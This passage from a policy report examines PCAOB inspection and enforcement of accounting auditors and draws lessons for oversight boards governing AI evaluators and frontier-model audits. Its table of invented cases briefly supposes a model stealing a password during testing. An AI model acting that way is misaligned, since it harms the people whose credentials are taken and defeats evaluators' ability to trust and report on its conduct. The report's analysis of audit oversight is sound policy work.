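Events after an audit are the hardest indicator to game. A board could record every case in which a model did something an auditor had concluded it could not do, or in which an auditor had to withdraw its report. This count would have the same faults as restatements, and an auditor with a clean record might only have been lucky. But inspectors could reopen the file in each case to see whether the auditor had missed warning signs or there had been none to find.

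## Whether inspection improves audits

Researchers cannot compare inspected auditors with similar uninspected ones within the United States, because the accounting board inspects every firm that audits public companies there. They have instead studied cases where foreign governments kept inspectors out, where inspections reached some firms years before others, and where inspectors criticised some firms much more heavily than their competitors.

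Most of these studies found that audits improved. They provide less evidence about which part of the system caused this, and they do not settle whether the improvement was worth the cost.

### Countries that kept inspectors out

Several countries, including China, barred the board from inspecting local auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Both groups had clients listed in the United States.

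The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. They also reported more material weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the inspection regime began, so the auditors in countries that allowed inspection were probably not better to begin with. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

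The main weakness of this evidence is that governments chose whether to let inspectors in, and those that did may have tightened other rules at the same time. Also, two of the three measures count warnings, and an auditor who fears criticism can issue more warnings without getting better at spotting trouble. The fall in earnings manipulation is harder to explain that way.

Being subject to inspection is also different from having been inspected. In *Blind Spots*, an earlier version of the study, Lamoreaux described access as "akin to the threat of inspection". Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) tried to separate the two in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*. They studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audit quality at these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection,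 beyond any effect of the threat. The board had no authority over these audits, so the improvement must have come through changes in how the auditor worked generally.

*Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, a study of how companies outside the United States borrow, suggests the opposite, that the threat of inspection mattered more than the inspection itself. If the threat is the main cause of improvement, a board can inspect a few auditors unpredictably and still influence the rest, but if auditors improve only after inspectors have reviewed their files, the board has to inspect all of them.

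### Whether investors noticed

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied how share prices respond to news about profits. If a company earns more than analysts forecast, its share price should rise more when investors trust the figures, so a stronger reaction to a surprise of the same size suggests that the accounts have become more credible.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full inspections of the larger firms in 2004 and took three years to inspect all the small ones. To study the effect of inspecting the larger firms, Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 companies that had US auditors with 579 foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors were not yet subject to inspection. They measured share price changes over the three days around each earnings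 announcement.

An earnings surprise of 1% moved a US-audited company's share price by 3.7% before the inspections and by about 4.4% afterwards, an increase of roughly a fifth. The effect was weak after the limited inspections and stronger after the full ones.

Other things changed in those years too, including company managers' behaviour after Enron. But the increase was not concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors. It was even stronger among companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement for internal-control audits, which makes that requirement an unlikely explanation.

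The test on small audit firms is cleaner, though it rests on only 1,338 annual observations. Gipper and colleagues compared US companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors were still waiting for an inspection. Share prices again reacted more strongly after inspection.

The results for large firms depend somewhat on how the analysis is done. When Gipper and colleagues allowed for each company's usual price movement around announcements, the effect shrank or lost statistical significance in some versions. It returned when they extended the period from four years to six. Gipper had been a research fellow at the accounting board and his co-author Leuz had advised it, but the board did not fund the study.

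The study has two larger limits. Share prices reflect what investors believed about audits, and investors can be wrong. The board also introduced new standards and penalties with its inspections, so the study measures the combined effect of all three.

Nemit Shroff of MIT asked whether greater trust made it easier for companies to raise money. In a 2015 draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, he studied companies outside the United States whose auditors the board had inspected, and matched them with similar companies. In the final version, he reports that after an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger for companies that were short of money and for those in countries where no regulator inspected auditors.

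The size of the effect is uncertain. Accounting Today's *Study supports PCAOB oversight in boosting investor confidence* gives figures of 0.5% and 0.3% from another version of the research. Shroff also found signs that lenders used financial covenants (conditions on a borrower's finances) more, whereas *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing* reports fewer and looser covenants. Inspection may well have helped companies to borrow, but the two studies give conflicting evidence about how.

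According to MIT Sloan's account of Shroff's research, investors seem not to notice better financial statements until the board publishes its inspection report, typically more than two years later. "Unless investors know you've improved quality, it doesn't make a difference," Shroff said.

*The association between PCAOB inspection reports and seasoned equity offering discounting* links reported deficiencies at small audit firms to larger discounts when their clients sell new shares. Yet earlier research found that US audit firms lose little market share after an unfavourable report. The reports' anonymity may be one reason clients rarely leave.

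### What auditors change after criticism

The best evidence on inspections in the United States concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. Auditors of larger companies must give an opinion on these controls, and an adverse opinion means the auditor found a material weakness.

By 2009 the SEC suspected that auditors were missing such weaknesses. From 2010 the accounting board told its inspectors to concentrate on the problem. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, give these figures for the Big Four:

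| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients that received an adverse opinion on controls | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| The same, among clients that later had to correct that year's accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Inspected audits with a deficiency in the work on controls | Not available | 3.8% | 32.7% |

Adverse opinions on companies' internal controls became more common after inspectors began looking at audits of those controls, but the controls might also have got worse. DeFond and Lennox therefore asked whether the audit firms that inspectors criticised most also changed most. They studied 13,933 opinions on internal controls from 102 firms.

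At a firm near the bottom of the range, with deficiencies in 2.7% of its inspected audits, the predicted chance that a client would then receive an adverse opinion was 2.0%. At a firm near the top, with deficiencies in 38.5%, it was 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the audit had no such effect, so auditors seem to have fixed the specific problems that inspectors identified.

Companies whose accounts later proved wrong also received more adverse opinions, and the link between bad accounts and adverse opinions did not weaken. Audit firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better results at their next inspection, so they had little to gain from issuing them indiscriminately. These findings suggest that the auditors had not simply become more pessimistic about every client to please the inspectors.

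This is good evidence that inspection can improve a specific kind of work, but the improvement started from a very low base. In 2013 the Big Four still gave a clean opinion on controls to 91% of the clients that later had to correct their accounts.

DeFond and Lennox could compare only firms that inspectors criticised more with firms they criticised less, so their study does not measure any benefit that inspection brought to all firms equally. In the published version (2017), they write that earlier research had found little evidence that inspections improve US audits, and that auditors are harshly critical of the programme. In interviews, auditors said that inspectors' findings mostly reflected differences in professional judgement.

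Some of the null results are very weak evidence. An earlier study by Gramling and colleagues found no link between inspectors' criticism of going-concern work and auditors' later going-concern opinions. DeFond and Lennox also found none when they examined the inspections from 2010 to 2013, but inspectors had raised the subject in only 5 of 2,226 audits, far too few to reveal an effect.

In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Daniel Aobdia found that after a Part I finding on an individual audit, auditors put more effort into that client's audit and into other audits by the same office or partner. The client was also more likely to change auditors. Audit firms can still keep their overall market share, because a client can learn about its own audit in private.

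According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, audit quality fell in the year after an inspection without a Part I finding, and the hours spent on the audit fell two years after the inspection. Aobdia suggests that auditors "might tend to relax a little" because passing makes another inspection of the same audit less likely the following year.

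Both changes could partly be a return to normal. A team that inspectors fault in an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year anyway, and one that passes in an unusually good year will probably do worse. The extra effort on audits that were not inspected is stronger evidence that inspection improves audits, because those audits were not chosen for being bad.

Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose a way to study how past results affect auditors' effort. In their model, the chance of a reported deficiency is:

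*r* = *q* × *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the auditor's work is deficient and *q* is the chance that inspectors detect and report a deficiency if there is one. Auditors can lower *π* by working harder. The board sets *q* higher for auditors with a bad record.

Suppose an auditor's work has a 30% chance of being deficient. If inspectors catch 50% of deficient work at firms with a clean record and 80% at firms with a bad one, the chance of a bad report is 15% with a clean record and 24% with a bad one. An auditor therefore has reason to work hard this year both to avoid criticism now and to avoid a tougher inspection next year. Existing studies cannot show how much each reason matters, and Liu and Matsuno have so far published only a plan for finding out.

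If the board inspects auditors with clean records less closely, auditors have a reason to earn a clean record, but Aobdia's results suggest that some put in less effort once they have one. For audits of catastrophic AI risks, it would be safer to keep inspecting auditors closely whatever their record. The board could reward good work in other ways, such as by publishing it.

### Why auditors respond

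For *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors from 20 countries, who made up 27% of the inspection staff at their boards. A large majority believed that auditors often responded to inspectors' comments by changing audit procedures and quality control systems. The changes they saw ranged from better documentation to the removal of partners.

The inspectors surveyed thought auditors responded to inspections mainly to avoid criticism in public reports and enforcement action. Some also thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about improving their work. Inspectors have an interest in believing that their job matters, so the survey is better evidence about auditors' motives than about audit quality.

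Comparisons between countries provide some evidence that inspection improves audits. In *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, Vanstraelen and colleagues (2026) studied the worldwide spread of national audit oversight boards and found that most of the countries they examined had one by 2020. A summary in Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors* reports that the boards improved audit quality, with some evidence that the effect depended on whether they disclosed inspection findings, on enforcement and on the type of oversight.

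Countries with strong institutions and close media scrutiny of auditors set up boards sooner, and either factor could improve audits without a board. Even so, the result counts against copying the accounting board's inspections without its public reports and penalties.

### The small firms that left

Inspection can also raise the average quality of audits by driving out bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 public clients each left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

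DeFond and Lennox judged the departing firms to be worse than the firms that stayed. Those that left were more likely to have avoided the profession's peer reviews or failed to comply with the board's rules, and their peer review and inspection reports were more critical. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from their new auditors. They concluded that inspections had improved audits by giving weak firms a reason to leave.

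Part of this argument is close to circular. A firm that avoids peer review and ignores the board's rules plainly dislikes oversight, so it would be likely to leave when oversight became compulsory, even if its audits were good. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, examined the accounts of the firms' clients instead. They did not find that the departing firms were worse, judged by accruals (the estimates in company accounts that managers can most easily adjust) or by restatements.

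The more critical peer reviews and the behaviour of the new auditors still suggest that some weak firms left. But the number of departures alone is poor evidence of improvement. Larger firms, including Armanino and CLA, have also left more recently, and Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* describes the reasons as unclear. One possible reason it gives is that firms wanted private equity investment, which conflicts with auditing public companies.

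### What inspection costs

Companies pay for inspection through the fee that funds the board and through what their auditors charge. DeFond and Lennox found that audit fees rose after inspectors reported more deficiencies in work on internal controls, but only at the large audit firms inspected every year. Clients of small firms may have been unwilling to pay more. In another study they cite, 12 of 18 auditors said it was hard to pass the cost of fixing deficiencies on to clients. If a client will not pay, the auditor has to absorb the cost or cut back on something else.

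The accounting board's 2026 budget comes to about $410,000 for each audit its inspectors reviewed in 2025. That overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also covers standards, registration and enforcement. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a limited frontier AI audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so an AI board that spent as much per inspected audit would roughly double the cost of the smallest audits it inspected.

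Some of the extra work is of little use. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, examines large audit firms' inspections of their own work. Staff could often predict which audits their firm would inspect, and concentrated their effort on those.

*Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, an earlier draft, found that the extra effort improved the client's accounts only where the firm's internal inspection programme was effective. Elsewhere, the effort probably went into excessive documentation. The firms ran these inspections, not the accounting board, but the result shows that more hours do not necessarily mean a better audit, which is a reason for caution about any study that measures only effort.

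Oversight may also change how companies behave. Managers who are stopped by an auditor from adjusting the accounts can still reach a profit target by cutting research or delaying maintenance. The accounts would then be accurate, but the business would be worse off. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) studies this problem using the dates on which foreign governments admitted inspectors, and counts lost innovation among the costs of oversight.

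An AI developer could respond in a similar way. If auditors checked a model's dangerous abilities closely but looked only briefly at security, the developer might move its best security engineers to work on passing the ability tests. That would make it easier to steal from the company, even though the audit had become more accurate.

How often a firm is inspected also affects its audits. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares clients of small and midsize firms inspected every year with clients of those inspected every three years, and finds that audit quality and fees differ between the two groups. The two groups of firms also differ in size, so inspection frequency may not explain the whole gap.

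Nobody has yet totaled these costs and compared them with the benefits. DeFond and Lennox say they cannot tell whether the improvements they found justify the higher fees and the cost of inspection, and Gipper and colleagues did not try to estimate a net benefit.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite in support of changing who pays auditors. The trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

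The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes at once:

| Change | Does the accounting board's system include it? |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random | No, companies choose their auditors |
| Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool | No, companies pay their auditors |
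| Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks | Only partly, because inspectors read files and usually cannot repeat the tests |
| In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports | No |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

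Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangements rather than from better auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

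This is much stronger evidence than any of the studies of the accounting board, because factories were assigned to the new system at random and the researchers could measure for themselves what the auditors were reporting on. It shows that changing auditors' incentives can turn a nearly worthless system into a useful one.

The study cannot show how much of the 80% fall in false reports was due to the back-checks, because no group of factories had only the back-checks. Independent assignment and payment might have halved the number of false reports, and back-checks might then have removed 60% of the rest, giving the 80% fall. But either the assignment and payment or the back-checks might equally have produced the whole fall alone.

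The effect of each change may also have depended on the others. An auditor who needs the factory's business next year may risk a false report even if someone might check it, and one with nothing to gain from lying may need very little checking. An AI board modelled on the PCAOB would inspect auditors but leave the auditee to choose and pay them, a combination the Gujarat study did not test.

Back-checking also involves more than reading an auditor's files. The technical staff in Gujarat returned to the chimney and took another reading, which could expose a false number even when the records looked in order. For AI, the closest equivalent is repeating the auditor's tests.

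A trial with four groups could separate the effects. Suppose New York City required 400 employers to file bias audits of their hiring software. It could divide them at random like this:

| | Employer chooses and pays the auditor | City assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund |
|---|---|---|
| No back-checks | 100 employers | 100 employers |
| Back-checks | 100 employers | 100 employers |

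In all four groups, researchers would recalculate the ratios from the original data to find out which audits were wrong, but only auditors in the bottom row would expect a check with consequences. If back-checks cut the share of seriously wrong audits from 30% to 15%, comparing the two rows, with 200 employers in each, would have about a 95% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether back-checks work better when the city pays would take a larger trial. There are too few frontier developers to run a trial like this on them.

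### How inspection could change AI auditors' behaviour

Fear of being caught by inspectors could matter more for AI auditors than for accountants. When an accountant misses a large error, a restatement, bankruptcy or lawsuit may follow. If an AI auditor wrongly reports that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the mistake could stay hidden for years because nobody tried to use the model that way, or because an attacker left no record of using it.

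Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million if its poor work came to light, and the chance of that without inspection is 1%. The expected cost of poor work is then $20,000. If inspectors had an independent 30% chance of spotting the problem, the expected cost would rise to about $614,000. Almost all of the deterrent would come from the inspectors, so most of it would disappear if they were incompetent or lenient.

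Fear of inspection could also lead auditors to issue too many warnings. DeFond and Lennox could check whether auditors were giving adverse opinions to the right companies, because some of those companies later had to correct their accounts. An AI board would rarely be able to check warnings this way. If it criticised auditors only for missing dangers, they could protect themselves by calling every model dangerous, and their warnings would soon become useless. Inspectors should therefore be as strict about unsupported warnings as about unsupported assurances.

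The most promising way for inspection to improve AI audits is probably by helping evaluators learn from one another. Audit methods are new, evaluators work separately, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can share. Inspectors who read several evaluators' files could see that one had found a much better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and the board could turn that method into general guidance without identifying the evaluator.

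Experience with internal controls suggests that auditors improve what inspectors examine and little else, so the choice of what to inspect would matter a great deal. The inspectors' expertise also matters. Aobdia notes, in a paper on measures of audit quality, that the PCAOB's inspectors are experienced former auditors. There are very few former AI auditors to hire, and inspectors who know less than the evaluators they inspect are more likely to teach them to keep tidy records than to run better tests.

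Driving out weak auditors could improve bias audits of hiring software, where other firms could take over the work. It is much riskier for audits of frontier models. If one of four capable evaluators left, the other three might not have enough staff to take on its work, and it might have left more because of the paperwork than because of the quality of its tests. A board should find out why auditors leave before it counts their leaving as a success.

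Investors' reaction will be the hardest effect to reproduce. Listed companies announce profits every quarter, and share prices respond within days. A frontier developer's investors may care more about its next model's capabilities than about whether an evaluator tested the current one properly. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people who own no shares in the company.

Other readers could take the investors' place if they used inspection reports to make decisions. A hospital could refuse to buy a system whose auditor had a record of unsupported conclusions, an insurer could charge the system's developer more, and a government could require a second audit before using the system. They would need the inspection report while the model was still in use, so a two-year delay, like the one in Shroff's research, would make it useless to most of them.

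## Sanctions: how auditors are investigated and punished

Most faults that PCAOB inspectors find are corrected without punishment. In 2024 inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency in 38% of the audits they reviewed, but the board completed only 51 disciplinary actions that year.

### From a tip to a court

A case goes through some or all of these steps. The rules come mainly from the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

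1. Enforcement staff learn of a possible violation from an inspection, a public filing, another regulator or a tip. The board does not pay for tips, according to the PCAOB's *Tips and Referrals*.
2. The staff investigate in secret. They can demand documents and sworn testimony from a registered firm and its employees, but they need an SEC subpoena to compel anyone else, including the firm's clients. They must tell the SEC if the case may involve a breach of securities law.
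3. The auditor can settle. Auditors settled 36 of the 37 actions that the board completed in 2025.
4. If the auditor fights the case, the board brings specific charges before a hearing officer whom it employs. The hearing is private unless the board finds good reason to open it and the parties agree.
5. The losing side can appeal to the board's members, and the auditor can then ask the SEC to review any sanction. That request suspends the sanction unless the SEC decides otherwise. The board may not announce the sanction in the meantime, as the PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions* explains.
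6. An auditor who loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

In September 2025 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in all the audits it had inspected at Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm. The following July it sanctioned the firm over six audits, according to *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026). Nobody had done the required second review of any of them. In three, the auditors had tested revenue by matching the client's ledger to its own invoices, without checking that the client had done the work or could collect the money. In another test, they had redone a client's valuation using the client's own assumptions.

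The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board revoked the registration of the audit firm Zhen Hui, barred its managing partner and fined them a total of $60,000. Both can apply to return after two years. An AI auditor would repeat the firm's mistake if it confirmed a developer's safety score by recalculating it from results the developer supplied.

### What the board can impose

The table shows the main sanctions and how often the board used them in 2025 against the 27 firms and 12 people it disciplined over audits. The counts come from *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, a review by Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses. The fine limits are per violation, before adjustment for inflation.

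| Sanction | Fault required | Use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Censure, a formal reprimand | Any violation | Every firm and person |
| Fine of up to $100,000 for a person or $2 million for a firm | Any violation | 38 of the 39 paid a fine of some size |
| Fine of up to $750,000 for a person or $15 million for a firm | Serious | Included above |
| Required remedies, such as training, new procedures or an outside consultant | Any violation | 22 firms that kept their registration |
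| Limits on what a firm or person may do | Serious | No individuals |
| Suspension | Serious | 1 person |
| Revocation of a firm's registration | Serious | 5 firms, 2 of them permanently |
| Bar on working for any registered firm | Serious | 11 people, 3 of them permanently |

"Serious" here means that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly, or was negligent more than once. The board can also suspend, bar or deregister an auditor for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

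A person barred by the PCAOB also needs consent from it or the SEC to take an accounting or financial management job at a public company. An AI board would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could hire a lenient auditor to run its safety testing as soon as the board had barred them from auditing.

### The enforcement record

From its creation to the end of 2025, the PCAOB completed 538 actions and imposed $112 million in fines. About three-quarters of that money came from cases completed under Erica Williams, who chaired the board from January 2022 to July 2025.

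| Year | Actions completed | Fines in cases about audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | 21 | $1.1 million |
| 2022 | 42 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 46 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 51 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 37 | $17.6 million |

The thirtyfold rise in fines between 2021 and 2024 mostly reflects which cases the PCAOB chose to pursue and how severely it punished them, since auditors' conduct did not worsen by that much. Of the 33 audit cases the PCAOB completed in 2025, it completed only five after its chair left, and those five accounted for less than 2% of the year's fines.

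Some of that drop may be temporary. Thomson Reuters' *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* points to a long government shutdown that autumn, but also reports that the board's 2026 budget cut enforcement funding by 15%. The board published no new disciplinary orders between 13 January and 21 July 2026.

Enforcement activity has since picked up. In November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*). It also moved to revoke the registrations of 97 firms at once, the largest mass revocation in its history according to O'Bannon (2026) in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*.

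The PCAOB's largest fine so far was $25 million, against KPMG's Dutch firm in April 2024. More than 500 of the firm's staff had cheated on internal training exams between 2017 and 2022 (Ho, 2024, *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*). The firm also repeatedly misled investigators about what it knew. The PCAOB barred the firm's former head of assurance, who had contributed directly to the violations (PCAOB, 2024).

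That case made up 70% of the 2024 total. Without it, total fines would have risen in 2025 instead of halving. The median fine on a firm rose from $60,000 to $175,000, while the largest fell to $3 million. The median fine on an individual in 2025 was $29,000.

The Dutch case was about exams and false statements rather than a faulty audit. The heavy fine still makes sense, because inspectors depend on auditors to answer truthfully. An AI board would depend on truthful answers even more if much of the evidence stayed on developers' computers.

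### Small fines, secrecy and late forms

The Big Four take in more than $200 billion a year worldwide, so $112 million over two decades is very little to them. The auditor with a $5 million client in the earlier example would lose an expected $2.5 million by insisting on a correction. At the same 5% chance of exposure, a $175,000 fine would add only $8,750 to the expected cost of staying quiet, and a $3 million fine would add $150,000.

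The main reply is that fines are only part of the punishment. In Flook's *After Jarkesy, Three Auditor Suits Test the PCAOB's Enforcement Powers*, Alison Forman of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, says that bars and revocations can matter much more than fines, particularly to individuals and small firms. A bar also affects the partner whose income depends on keeping one client happy, whereas the firm may pay a fine out of all the partners' profits. But the number of individuals disciplined over audits fell from 25 in 2024 to 12 in 2025.

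Secrecy protects auditors from losing clients over charges that may prove false. But it also lets companies go on hiring an auditor without knowing that the board has found it guilty. Mondaq's *An Assessment of the PCAOB's Enforcement Program to Date Under Sarbanes-Oxley* notes that appeals can take years and that auditors have little reason to agree to a public hearing. An auditor that has been found guilty therefore has a reason to appeal even when it expects to lose.

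If findings against AI auditors took years to become public, every model involved could be out of use by then. An AI board could keep charges private but publish any finding of guilt after the first hearing, marked as under appeal. If a faulty test might have missed a dangerous ability, the board should warn the auditor's current clients and their regulators earlier, in confidence.

Two changes from July 2026, described in Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), make the accounting board's public orders less informative. Settled orders will usually name the audited company only if its problems are already public or another regulator is acting against it. This protects companies that may have done nothing wrong, but it makes the orders less useful to investors. Auditors who settle will also generally be free to deny the board's findings afterwards, and readers will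 have no hearing record to help them decide whom to believe.

Christina Ho, the former board member, complains in her Cato Institute article that the board wasted effort on late paperwork. About 27% of its orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor infractions such as late forms, and they produced 6% of the fines. These shares don't measure staff time, and simple cases may take very little. A board also needs the forms to know who is auditing whom, but a disciplinary order is a cumbersome response to a form a few days late. A board for AI auditors could charge an automatic late fee and save its investigators for bad audits.

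### Can a board judge its own cases?

The accounting board investigates auditors, charges them and employs the officers who hear the cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use a similar in-house process to fine people for securities fraud, because the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gives them a right to a jury. The board is a private corporation, but it counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

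By November 2024, three auditors were suing the PCAOB anonymously, according to Flook. They argued that a jury should decide on the board's fines because those fines, like the SEC's, are meant to punish. The board did not concede this, and also argued that suspending or revoking a registration is a different kind of remedy that does not require a jury.

Other courts have mostly rejected challenges of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court's In-House Judge Ruling* (2025) found that challengers lost 34 of 38 rulings. In January 2026 a federal judge held that *Jarkesy* restricts in-house fines but not bans from an industry (DLA Piper, *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy*, 2026). Under that reasoning, the accounting board would still be able to impose bans, its strongest sanction.

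But the law is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes a March 2026 appeals ruling that the Federal Trade Commission must go to court even to order a company to stop deceptive advertising. To decide whether an agency must go to court, several courts ask whether the charge resembles a claim that people could traditionally bring there. One court allowed in-house fines for breaking technical rules on shipping hazardous materials by air. The same court rejected in-house fines where the Labor Department had accused a farm of breaking its agreement with workers, because the charge resembled an ordinary contract dispute. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the farm case.

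The suits against the accounting board have not produced an answer:

- The board closed its investigation of a Texas firm without charges in December 2024, which ended that firm's suit, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Defeats Illegal Investigation by Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2025).
- Another audit firm dropped its challenge in September 2025 after agreeing to settle, Law360's *Doe v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* reports.
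- In two combined cases in Washington, both sides asked the court in autumn 2025 to rule without a trial. The Justice Department sided with the board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). In June 2026 an appeals court ruled that an accountant suing the board had to use his own name. That decision, described in King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge* (2026), left the constitutional questions open.

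A FINRA-style regulator for AI would face the same risk, since Ryan (2026) argues that *Jarkesy* should apply to FINRA as well as to the accounting board. How courts rule on this could also affect how an AI board writes its standards. A charge that an auditor failed to keep its test logs looks like a breach of a technical rule, while a charge that it lacked "due care" looks more like an ordinary negligence suit, which juries have long decided. Broad principles stay useful for longer than detailed rules, but fines for breaking them may therefore be easier to challenge.

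Congress could avoid most of this trouble when it creates the board. The Congressional Research Service suggests letting the accused choose to have the case heard in federal court, or having an agency make a preliminary finding that the government must prove to a jury before collecting a penalty. Either option would be slower when an auditor contested the case, but nearly all auditors settle.

### Revocation when there are few auditors

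Arthur Andersen's collapse shows what can happen when the authorities destroy a large auditor. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice over the shredding of Enron records. Clients had already begun to leave, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and the number of large accounting firms fell from five to four.

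If the board revoked the registration of one of the Big Four's US firms, many large companies would be left with two or three possible auditors, some of which might be ineligible because they sold the company other services. The Big Four therefore have good reason to doubt that the board would ever do this, but a small firm like Zhen Hui does not.

The market for frontier AI audits is even smaller. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of evaluators, so if it were barred, both developers would lose an evaluator. A developer might welcome losing an evaluator that criticizes it, and could file complaints to encourage this. California's power to remove auditors from its registry carries the same risk.

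A milder punishment can deter auditors more than a harsher one if they think the board is more likely to use it. Suppose an auditor would lose $10 million if the board revoked its registration, but sees only a 2% chance of that happening if it is caught. The expected cost is $200,000. If it sees a 60% chance of a $1 million fine instead, the expected cost is $600,000.

Large fines have problems of their own here. A fine that Accenture would barely notice could close a small nonprofit, and a donor-funded evaluator would be paying with its donors' money. A board could scale fines to an auditor's income and rely more on other sanctions:

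- It could stop an evaluator from doing one kind of work, such as biological testing, while letting the rest continue.
- It could require an outside reviewer to approve the evaluator's reports for a year, at the evaluator's expense.
- It could make the evaluator pay a competitor to repeat the faulty audit.
- It could bar the people responsible and leave their colleagues at work.
- It could revoke a registration with several months' notice, so that developers had time to find a replacement.

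The board should keep the power to revoke the registration of auditors who falsify evidence, since a false audit is worse than none. The threat of revocation would become more credible as more evaluators entered the market.

### Honest mistakes and negligence

An evaluator can do careful work and still be wrong, because nobody yet knows how to bring out everything a model can do. If a board punished every wrong conclusion, evaluators would hedge all their reports or refuse the hardest audits. But careless evaluators would escape punishment if the board excused every error as a limit of the science.

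In 2024, the accounting board changed its rules so that it could punish individuals who negligently contributed to their firm's violations. Previously, it had to show that they had been reckless. In the SEC's *Three from the PCAOB*, a commissioner objected that auditors would fear second-guessing and avoid jobs in quality control. The board had promised not to punish "isolated, good-faith errors in professional judgment", and expected only two or three extra cases a year. The commissioner doubted that the board would keep this promise when judging difficult decisions in hindsight.

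Whether an error counts as negligence should depend on what a competent evaluator would have done on the day the auditor signed the report. The table applies this test to invented cases.

| What happened | Fault | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator used the best known methods, and months later a researcher found a better one that revealed a dangerous ability | None | New guidance and a new test |
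| The evaluator chose between two defensible methods and recorded its reasons, but most colleagues would have chosen the other | None | A clearer standard, if the choice matters |
| The evaluator did not notice that its software was stopping tests early | Negligence | Repeat the tests at its own expense, with a heavier penalty if it happens again |
| The lead tester saw the model steal a password and left it out of the report | Knowing misconduct | A bar on the tester and a large fine |

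A board could guard against hindsight bias by giving the engagement file to several experienced evaluators without telling them what the model later did. If most of them would have accepted the evidence, the board should not bring a case. This would work only if the evaluator under investigation had recorded their reasons in the file at the time, so honest evaluators would have a strong motive to do so.

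Evaluators should also be able to ask for advice beforehand. Since June 2026 audit firms have been able to consult the PCAOB's staff about its standards, but Gibson Dunn notes that the staff won't answer questions that depend on an auditor's judgment, such as how much evidence is enough. Those are the questions AI evaluators most need help with. An AI board could answer them and publish the answers with names removed.

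### Lawsuits and legal protection

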